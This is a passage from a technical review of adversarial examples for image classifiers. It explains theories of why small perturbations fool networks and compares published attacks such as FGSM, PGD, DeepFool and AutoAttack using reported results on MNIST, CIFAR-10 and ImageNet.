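The problem is harder with more than two classes. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to this case, the gradient combines the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Those probabilities shift as the image changes, so the best direction at the clean image may not be the best over the whole step.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same calculation to explain why small perturbations can change a classifier's output so much. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that size. But a linear unit adds up the effects of all the changes. If its weight vector has n entries with an average magnitude of m, a sign step changes its output by ε·m·n. The effect on the output therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no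 pixel changes by more than ε.

If m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the output changes by 0.03 for an MNIST image and by 5.9 for an ImageNet-sized input. The larger change would be more than enough to reverse the gap of 1.9 between the car and cat logits in the earlier softmax example.

Random noise doesn't add up in this way, because about half of the changes raise the output and the rest lower it. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical change to the output is ε·m·√n, or 0.015. A sign step of the same size changes the output 388 times as much.

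Lyu and colleagues made a related calculation of how often random noise produces an adversarial example. Suppose the nearest decision boundary is flat and the noise has the same root-mean-square size as the smallest adversarial perturbation. The noise crosses the boundary only if its component perpendicular to the boundary is at least √n standard deviations towards it, where n is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, that is 28 standard deviations. So although high dimension makes adversarial examples easy to construct, random noise will almost never produce one.

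They tested this account on a lightly regularised softmax classifier for MNIST, predicting its error under noise from the measured distances to the boundary. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the predicted error was 12.1% and the actual error was 12.0%. At 0.3, the predicted error was 25.5% and the actual error was 40.1%. The second prediction was too low because they had counted only one direction per image, and stronger noise can push an image across a boundary in more directions.

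### The linear explanation and its tests

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for this analysis of linear models to apply. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, or maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions. Engineers chose these units because nearly linear functions are easier to train. Even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped curve, operate mostly in the part of the curve that is almost straight. According to the linear explanation, this near-linearity makes the networks vulnerable.

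If the theory is right, a step designed for a linear model should also fool a deep one, and it does. This is limited evidence, because any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance. The other tests are more specific.

If networks are nearly linear, moving an image along the sign direction should produce long, unbroken stretches of wrong answers. A network would instead alternate between right and wrong answers if adversarial examples sat in tiny pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 back and forth along the sign direction and plotted a maxout network's ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight line segments, and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of ε. The network classified the digit correctly only in a narrow band around the original image. The plot covers a single digit, but it is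 hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets.

Linearity might also explain why different models often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final step. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored template and is much less linear.

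| Agreement with the maxout network's wrong class | Softmax | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| Over all the maxout network's errors | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only when both models were wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first row by the second shows that the softmax classifier was wrong on about 65% of these images and the RBF network on about 29%. The softmax figure of 84.6% fits the hypothesis well. The RBF figure of 54.3% fits less well, because the RBF network was meant as the nonlinear comparison and random guessing among nine wrong digits would give only about 11%. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time when both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to mean that the RBF network has a strong linear component. It may also be that some digits are easy to mistake for particular others, whatever the model. A comparison with the errors that the models share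 on clean images would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used RBF networks to argue that less linear models resist the attack. FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave a shallow RBF network a 55.4% error rate on MNIST, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. An altered digit is far from every template, so all the outputs are low, and a user could reject such an input. However, RBF networks generalise poorly. The researchers tried to build deeper models with similar units, but every one that resisted the attack had high training error.

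A linear function also keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, which should make linear models very confident about meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their MNIST classifiers 10,000 images of pure noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35% for the maxout network, 59.8% for the shallow softmax classifier and 0% for the RBF network. The RBF result fits the linear explanation. But the deep maxout network did much worse than the softmax classifier, which really is linear, so linearity can't be the only factor.

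"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two competing ideas. The first was that adversarial examples exploit each network's random quirks, which averaging several networks should cancel out. The test averaged the predictions of twelve maxout networks trained with different random seeds. FGSM produced a 91.1% error rate when aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% when aimed at just one member. Because the networks shared a design and training data, this rules out quirks that come from the random seed but is only weak evidence about a more varied ensemble. The second idea was that a model trained to describe what digits look like, rather than only to tell them apart, would not be fooled by altered ones. An attack on one such model, a type of Boltzmann machine, raised its error rate from 0.88% to 97.5%.

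### The dispute over dimension

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) mainly disputes the ε·m·n argument. It points out that the clean output wᵀx also grows in proportion to n, provided that the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so adding pixels does not make the perturbation larger relative to the clean output.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, filling in the new pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Raising its error to 99% took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155. The attack was hardly any easier on the large images, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

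This is a good objection to the original argument, but it depends on how the clean output grows. In an enlarged digit, each new pixel repeats its neighbours, so the evidence for the right class grows along with the attack. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms of wᵀx mostly cancel and the sum grows only like √n. The attack still adds ε·m·n to the output, so its effect relative to the clean output grows like √n.

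Mathematicians have proved that random networks behave in the second way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that a step of length roughly ‖x‖/√n along the raw gradient is enough to reverse the output's sign. For an ImageNet-sized input, this is about 0.26% of ‖x‖, up to a constant factor in the theorems. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to deeper fully connected networks.

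Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved it for convolutional networks, the kind most often used for images. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step reverses the decision, and the length of that step does not grow with the input. Their argument has three parts:

1. The network's score at the clean image is at most a in size.
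2. The gradient there has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

If the attacker keeps following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C, the slope never drops below 2C/3. The score therefore changes by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign reverses. With a = 1 and C = 1, for example, a path of length 2 changes the score by at least 1.33. A more technical version of the proof replaces the path with a single step.

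The third part is a precise form of the claim that networks are nearly linear over the distance that matters, so these theorems support the linear explanation more directly than any of the 2014 experiments do. But they apply to untrained networks with random weights. Daniely and Mehalel also assume a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not increase too much, and units that are smooth, unlike ordinary rectified linear units. In principle, the results might not hold at all after training.

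Other theorems apply to any classifier but make assumptions about the images. They use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point is close to any given region that fills at least half the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, summarise one of these theorems, by Shafahi and colleagues. If a classifier gives a label to less than half of the space of possible images, the other labels together fill at least half, so almost every point is close to one of them. The probability that an image of that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a different label is at least

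1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density of that class's images. If the images are spread evenly over the whole space, U = 1 and the probability at ε = 1 is over 99%. For an ImageNet-sized input, ε = 1 is an average change of less than one step on the 0–255 scale. Real photographs are nothing like evenly spread, however. If a class filled only a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the space, U would be at least 2ⁿ and the formula would guarantee nothing.

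Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and tested each size. The fraction of the space that a class occupies fell exponentially as the number of pixels rose, so the theorem's main assumption fails. Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions, on both ordinary networks and networks built to be robust. The extra distortion needed to reach a chosen class was small and also decreased as resolution rose.

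This looks like the opposite of what Tanay and Griffin found with enlarged digits. Two differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. A high-resolution photograph contains real detail that a smaller copy lacks, and the later experiment attacked deep networks rather than a linear classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the images or the design of the networks. Their result supports the claim that dimension matters in practice, but no existing proof explains why it matters for trained networks and real photographs.

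Input size also cannot explain why one network is more robust than another that takes the same images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) therefore attributes adversarial examples instead to the dimension of the network's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a class. According to the paper, this dimension correlates with robustness and can be reduced by changing the training method.

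### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also objected that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They built two classes of 100-by-100 images whose left halves were random noise. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine separated the classes perfectly, giving almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. To change its output, an attacker has to turn the right half past mid-grey, and by then a person would also be unsure of the class. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and its input has 10,000 dimensions.

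"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues that adversarial examples depend on the angle of the decision boundary between the classes. Images of a given kind vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the images hardly vary can bring it very close to all of them without changing how any of them is classified.

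For example, suppose one class lies at (1, 0), the other at (−1, 0), and no image varies along the second axis. A classifier with weights (1, 0) classifies both correctly, and each lies a distance of 1 from the boundary. A classifier with weights (1, 10) also classifies both correctly, but the distance is only 1/√101, or about 0.1. The two classifiers have the same test accuracy, but an attacker needs a perturbation only about a tenth as long to fool the tilted one.

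Tanay and Griffin measured tilt as an angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. They calculated that if the variance along one direction is a millionth of that along another, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images.

They then trained support vector machines on MNIST 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. With the strongest penalty, the tilt was about 5% of a right angle, and the perturbations were visible and looked roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. With weak penalties, the tilt reached 92%, the classifier overfitted, and the perturbations became faint and noisy, much like those that fool deep ImageNet networks. Tanay and Griffin suggested that adversarial examples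 for deep networks might also be a symptom of overfitting.

Boundary tilting seems more a correction to the linear explanation than a rival to it. The classifiers are still linear, and FGSM is still exact for them, but the tilt determines whether FGSM's perturbation is tiny or obvious. The weakest part of the theory is the step from support vector machines to deep networks. Tanay and Griffin had no way to regularise a deep network that would test this step, and their penalty stopped working even for linear classifiers once they rescaled the pixels before training. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

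### Non-robust features

If adversarial examples came from overfitting, the perturbations would be meaningless outside the model that produced them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they contain patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1,

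- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive;
- f is robustly useful if the average is still positive after an attacker has changed each image to make y·f as low as possible.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. For a linear feature f(x) = wᵀx, the one-step formula is exact, and an L∞ attack of size ε lowers the feature's average by ε‖w‖₁. If the average is 0.5 and ‖w‖₁ is 10, an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers it to −0.5, so the feature now indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a classifier from using such features.

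Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain non-robust features. They took each training image, chose a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as the target, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled throughout, with dogs marked as cats. They trained a new network on this set and tested the network on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

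| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Only the perturbation connected the training images to their new labels, yet the network learned enough from it to classify ordinary photographs. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy.

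Gabriel Goh replied that the perturbations might also have slightly strengthened robust features, and that this leakage could account for some of the accuracy. He found a small effect with random targets. The experiment with fixed targets largely answers his objection. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned from the visible dog would call ordinary dogs cats. Robust features would therefore push accuracy below chance, so the 43.7% must come from something else.

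Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy and a fair amount of robustness. This suggests that the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the model, and the linear explanation leaves out the role of the data.

The results are strong evidence that overfitting doesn't fully explain adversarial examples, but they don't show that every adversarial example uses a non-robust feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't. These failed to transfer to other models, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist.

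Their account is compatible with most of the linear explanation. Dimension and linearity explain how thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one, and non-robust features explain why training gives weight to the patterns those changes imitate. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, combined the two explanations in an exactly solvable linear model. They found some directions in the data that a classifier can defend without losing accuracy, and others where every gain in robustness reduces accuracy.

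### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features if few of them are active at once, which is called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary images, and the network can learn to suppress it.

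An attacker can make the interference add up. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.01 raises the target by 0.5. This is the ε·m·n argument applied to the network's internal features instead of the pixels, and the attacker can do this at every layer.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable to a one-step L2 attack. The exception was a dip in vulnerability when features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

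The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody can measure superposition directly in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network, than on the ordinary one. Less superposition would produce this result, but robust networks may also ignore much of the fine detail in an image, which would make their activity simpler and easier to rebuild regardless of superposition. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in a real network and test whether its robustness changed too.

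## Experiments with full access to the model

In white-box experiments, a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because a better attack might succeed within the same budget. This matters for several of the experiments below.

### FGSM on undefended networks

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested FGSM on networks with no defence:

| Network | Dataset | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
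|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of MNIST digits by a quarter of the brightness range. They justified this seemingly large change by pointing out that nearly every pixel in these images represents either "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The softmax classifier had the highest error, as the linear explanation predicts. The maxout network classified about one in ten altered digits correctly, but it was much more confident in its mistakes than the softmax classifier was.

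Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also found that FGSM cut a small convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.2% to 6.4%.

The best-known FGSM example is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon after an invisible change of ε = 0.007. Kurakin and colleagues later tested FGSM on Inception v3 and measured a top-1 error of 63% to 69% for perturbation budgets between 2 and 32 on the 0–255 scale, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget made little difference. The network already misclassified about 22% of the clean images. If those stayed wrong, FGSM succeeded on only 53% to 60% of the images the network had classified correctly.

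### The raw gradient

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, dropped the sign function and followed the gradient itself. Their fast gradient value method (FGV) uses the direction

η = ∇ₓ loss(x, y)

and then looks for the shortest distance along it that changes the label:

1. Compute the input gradient once, at the clean image.
2. Add it to the image at larger and larger scales until the classifier's answer changes.
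3. Run a binary search between the last scale that failed and the one that worked.

The experiments used only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so rounding could not undo a successful attack. They also used FGSM only to set a direction, then searched along it for the smallest perturbation that succeeded, so both methods are smallest-perturbation attacks here.

The two directions look very different. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a pen stroke has a gradient entry of 0.5 and a pixel in the empty background has an entry of 0.001. FGSM changes both by the same amount, so its perturbations cover almost the whole image. FGV changes the edge pixel 500 times as much as the background pixel, so its perturbations stay mostly on and around the digit.

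As the derivation of the sign step predicts, FGSM needed a noticeably smaller L∞ change than FGV to fool LeNet on MNIST. But Rozsa and colleagues thought the L∞ and L2 norms were poor guides to what people see. Shifting a picture slightly to one side hardly alters its appearance, yet it changes many pixel values sharply along every strong edge. They proposed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS), which has two stages:

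1. Shift, rotate or stretch the altered image to line it up with the original as well as possible.
2. Compare the two with the structural similarity index (SSIM), an existing measure of image quality.

SSIM looks at a small window around each pixel and multiplies three factors, for brightness, contrast and structure:

(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) × (σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)

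Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ the standard deviation and σₓᵧ the covariance between the images x and y. The constants C prevent division by zero. PASS is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

FGV's adversarial digits had significantly higher PASS scores than FGSM's, despite their larger L∞ distances. In one example, FGV changed pixels by up to 22 levels to make LeNet label a 9 as a 4, and the altered image had a PASS score of 0.979.

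Some of this advantage follows from the formula. In a flat black background, the original's standard deviation is 0 and the contrast factor reduces to C₂/(σᵧ² + C₂), which drops quickly once there is any speckle. MNIST images are mostly flat background, so SSIM penalises FGSM heavily on them. People probably notice speckle on plain black, but Rozsa and colleagues report no test in which people judged the images, so it is unclear how well PASS matches human perception.

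### The hot/cold method

FGSM and FGV each give one direction per image. Rozsa and colleagues wanted many, and their hot/cold method gets a different one for each wrong class. It starts from the logits h, chooses a target class t (hot) and marks the current class y as cold. The direction is

η = |h_t|·∇ₓh_t − h_y·∇ₓh_y

so the attacker raises the target's logit and lowers the current one, ignoring the other classes. Take the car picture from the softmax example, with logits of 5.1 for car and 3.2 for cat, and suppose again that brightening a pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 2 and lowers the car logit at a rate of 1. With cat as the target, the pixel's entry is 3.2 × 2 + (−5.1) × (−1) = 11.5, so the attacker brightens it. The line search then sets the size of the change as before.

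The hot/cold method is an early example of using a single gradient computation to target a chosen class. Its perturbations had PASS scores similar to FGV's. Taking the sign of a hot/cold direction lowered the score considerably, which suggests that the sign function also caused FGSM's low scores.

Perturbing an image in a different direction can also succeed where using the gradient of the loss fails. On a photograph of a goldfish, FGSM and FGV changed GoogLeNet's classification only after distorting the image so much that Rozsa and colleagues counted both attempts as failures. Hot/cold directions aimed at two different classes produced acceptable images, which the network labelled "mud turtle" and "box turtle".

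Rozsa and colleagues wanted these images mainly as training data. Random distortions are an inefficient source of hard examples. Of a million that they generated with the InfiMNIST tool, only about 2.2% fooled a LeNet. They trained three LeNets, made adversarial examples for each and fine-tuned each network three times. They also tried enlarging the perturbations by 5% to push the images past the decision boundary.

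| Extra training images | Error on clean digits | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Hot/cold, nine targets, enlarged by 5% | 0.673% | 14.85% |
| Hot/cold, nine targets | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| One million random distortions | 0.697% | 48.35% |
| FGV | 0.697% | 29.61% |
| Hot/cold, five targets | 0.723% | 21.52% |
| Sign of hot/cold, five targets | 0.733% | 29.29% |
| FGSM | 0.790% | 31.06% |
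| None | 0.937% | 64.21% |

Variety clearly helped against the altered digits, but the test favoured the hot/cold method, since versions of it produced 12 of the 14 kinds of altered digit in the test set. The hot/cold set with nine targets was also much larger, with about 340,000 images to FGV's 37,663. The results on clean digits are harder still to interpret, because the fine-tuned LeNets trained for 20,000 iterations beyond the basic networks' 10,000, and there was no comparison with a network that spent the extra time on clean digits alone. FGV against FGSM is a fairer comparison. FGV did better on both altered and clean digits, but its lead on clean digits is within the spread between runs.

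They also fine-tuned GoogLeNet on the ordinary ImageNet training set mixed with about 250,000 hot/cold images, after which its top-1 error was 30.55%. They reported an improvement of 0.000207 percentage points per added image, which must be a mistake because it would add up to about 52 points over 250,000 images.

### Steps towards a target class

Kurakin and colleagues aimed FGSM at a chosen class more directly, by swapping the true label for the target and reversing the sign:

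x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y_target))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to reduce the loss. The target was either a random class or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability on the clean image.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the least likely class as a target to produce more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the model classify a dog as an aeroplane.

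### Taking many small steps

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* also introduced the iterative form of FGSM, under the name of the basic iterative method. I-FGSM works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α according to the sign of its entry.
4. Clip each pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.
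5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of iterations.

As a formula, with x₀ as the clean image:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α·sign(∇ₓ loss(xₙ, y))}

If ε = 16, for example, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116, and one that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each step changed a pixel by one level. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, which is 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This let a pixel reach the edge of its range with a few steps to spare.

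The iterative least-likely-class method is the same loop with the target's label and a minus sign:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ − α·sign(∇ₓ loss(xₙ, y_LL))}

where y_LL is the least likely class for the clean image. The target stays the same throughout.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the methods on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and perturbation budgets (ε) from 2 to 128. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy at ε = 2. Accuracy then stayed at about that level until ε = 32 and fell almost to zero at ε = 128, where people couldn't recognise the images either. I-FGSM lowered accuracy more than FGSM below ε = 48 but stopped improving at larger budgets. The iterative least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets.

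Kurakin and colleagues give exact accuracies for ordinary Inception v3 networks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Converted to top-1 error rates, they are:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| I-FGSM | 68.6% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Iterative least likely class | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

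The iterative least-likely-class method reportedly fools the network more than 99% of the time, but only at ε = 16. This rate includes every wrong answer, whether or not the network chose the target class.

I-FGSM did much worse than the least-likely-class method, which is odd because both used the same number of steps and I-FGSM could succeed with any wrong class. At ε = 16, I-FGSM left 25.9% of the images correctly classified, while the least-likely-class method left 0.7%. So at least a quarter of all the images had an adversarial example within the budget that I-FGSM failed to find.

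Kurakin and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible cause, though probably not the whole explanation, is that the cross-entropy gradient for the true class shrinks when the network is almost certain of that class, while the gradient for an unlikely class stays large. A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so the shrinkage should only matter if gradient entries round to zero. Inception v3's training also normally includes label smoothing, which discourages near-certain predictions.

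### Why one large step overshoots

FGSM computes the slope of the loss once, at the clean image, and then moves the full distance ε. If the loss curves, the best direction at the start may be a bad one farther along.

For a made-up example, let m be the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and suppose that moving a distance t along the sign direction gives

m(t) = 1 − 0.6t + 0.05t²

The classifier is wrong when m is negative, which happens for t between 2 and 10. FGSM with ε = 6 reaches m = −0.8 and succeeds. With ε = 16, it reaches m = 4.2, which leaves the classifier further from a mistake than it was at the start. An attack that takes steps of 1 and recomputes the slope at each step stops at t = 6, where the slope is zero, and succeeds with either budget.

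In a real image, the gradient can change sign at a different point for each pixel, so an iterative attack can correct some pixels while continuing to move others. Kurakin and colleagues found that the resulting perturbations were finer than FGSM's and did not always lie on the edge of the permitted range. Printing and photographing the image destroys these finer changes more easily than FGSM's.

Mądry and colleagues found more direct evidence of curvature. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image. Under a linear approximation, such perturbations would lower the loss.

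### DeepFool's step length

DeepFool also uses repeated linear approximations, but it calculates the length of each step instead of using an ε chosen by the attacker. At each step, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the gap between the original class's logit and each other class's logit, along with the gradient of that gap. Dividing the gap by the gradient's length gives the approximate distance to that class's boundary. Moving toward the nearest boundary usually changed the label in fewer than three steps. The attack then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary.

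The class with the nearest decision boundary can differ from the class with the second-highest score. In the car picture, the score for car is 1.9 above the score for cat and 6.8 above the score for frog. If the gradients of these gaps have lengths of 10 and 50, dividing each gap by its gradient's length gives distances of 0.19 to cat and 0.136 to frog, so DeepFool moves the picture toward frog.

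For the L∞ norm, the step becomes

(gap/‖w‖₁)·sign(w)

where w is the gradient of the target's logit minus the gradient of the original class's logit. This is a sign step like FGSM's, but its length depends on how far away the boundary seems to be.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two attacks on six networks. The sizes below are averages, relative to the norm of the image:

| Network | DeepFool, L2 | FGSM, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ | FGSM, L∞ |
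|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not reported | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not reported | not reported |

The L2 columns exaggerate FGSM's weakness, because the sign step is designed for L∞. Under L∞, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. As a comparison of the two directions, this is still unfair to FGSM, because DeepFool chose a size for each image, while FGSM used one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images. A line search like the one Rozsa and colleagues used would have made the comparison fairer. FGSM was about ten times faster than DeepFool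 on the ImageNet networks.

On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not reach a 100% error rate with FGSM, however large they made ε. Overshooting would produce this result.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues treated the fixed-budget problem as ordinary constrained optimisation and solved it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α·sign(∇ₓ loss(xₙ, y)))

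The projection Π returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel, so the step is identical to I-FGSM's. The main difference is that PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget, while I-FGSM starts at the clean image. The attacker can then restart PGD from other random points and keep the best result.

Random starts also let Mądry and colleagues study the loss around an image. PGD might stop at a local maximum when a much higher one is nearby. To check how often this happens, they took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. But for any one image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers.

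Madry et al. concluded that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist every other attack of this kind. Their evidence was suggestive, but all their PGD runs used the same loss and the same kind of step, so they could not show what an attack with a different loss would find.

The gap between FGSM and PGD is easiest to see on networks with some resistance. Mądry and colleagues attacked two networks that they had trained on PGD examples and measured the accuracy that remained:

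| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

Evaluating the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least ten points. On MNIST, FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The strongest version of PGD lowered accuracy by 9.5 points but computed 2,000 gradients for each image.

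### AutoAttack

PGD became the usual test for new defences, and many appeared to pass. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that this was often because PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss weakened the attack.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and adds some of the previous movement to each new step. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After halving, it returns to the best image so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments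 later.

When the logits are large enough, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, which is also what stopped L-BFGS on defensively distilled networks. Multiplying every logit in the car example by 100 would have this effect without changing which class has the highest logit, so PGD would fail even though the classifier was no more robust. Croce and Hein found this effect in one published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better.

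They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(true logit − highest other logit)/(highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the car picture this is −1.9/6.8, or −0.28. Scaling the logits by 100 doesn't change it, and it becomes positive once another class has a higher logit than the true one.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

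- APGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches one of nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's outputs but no gradients.

AutoAttack users set only the norm and the budget. Croce and Hein ran the attack on 49 published models with deterministic defences. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

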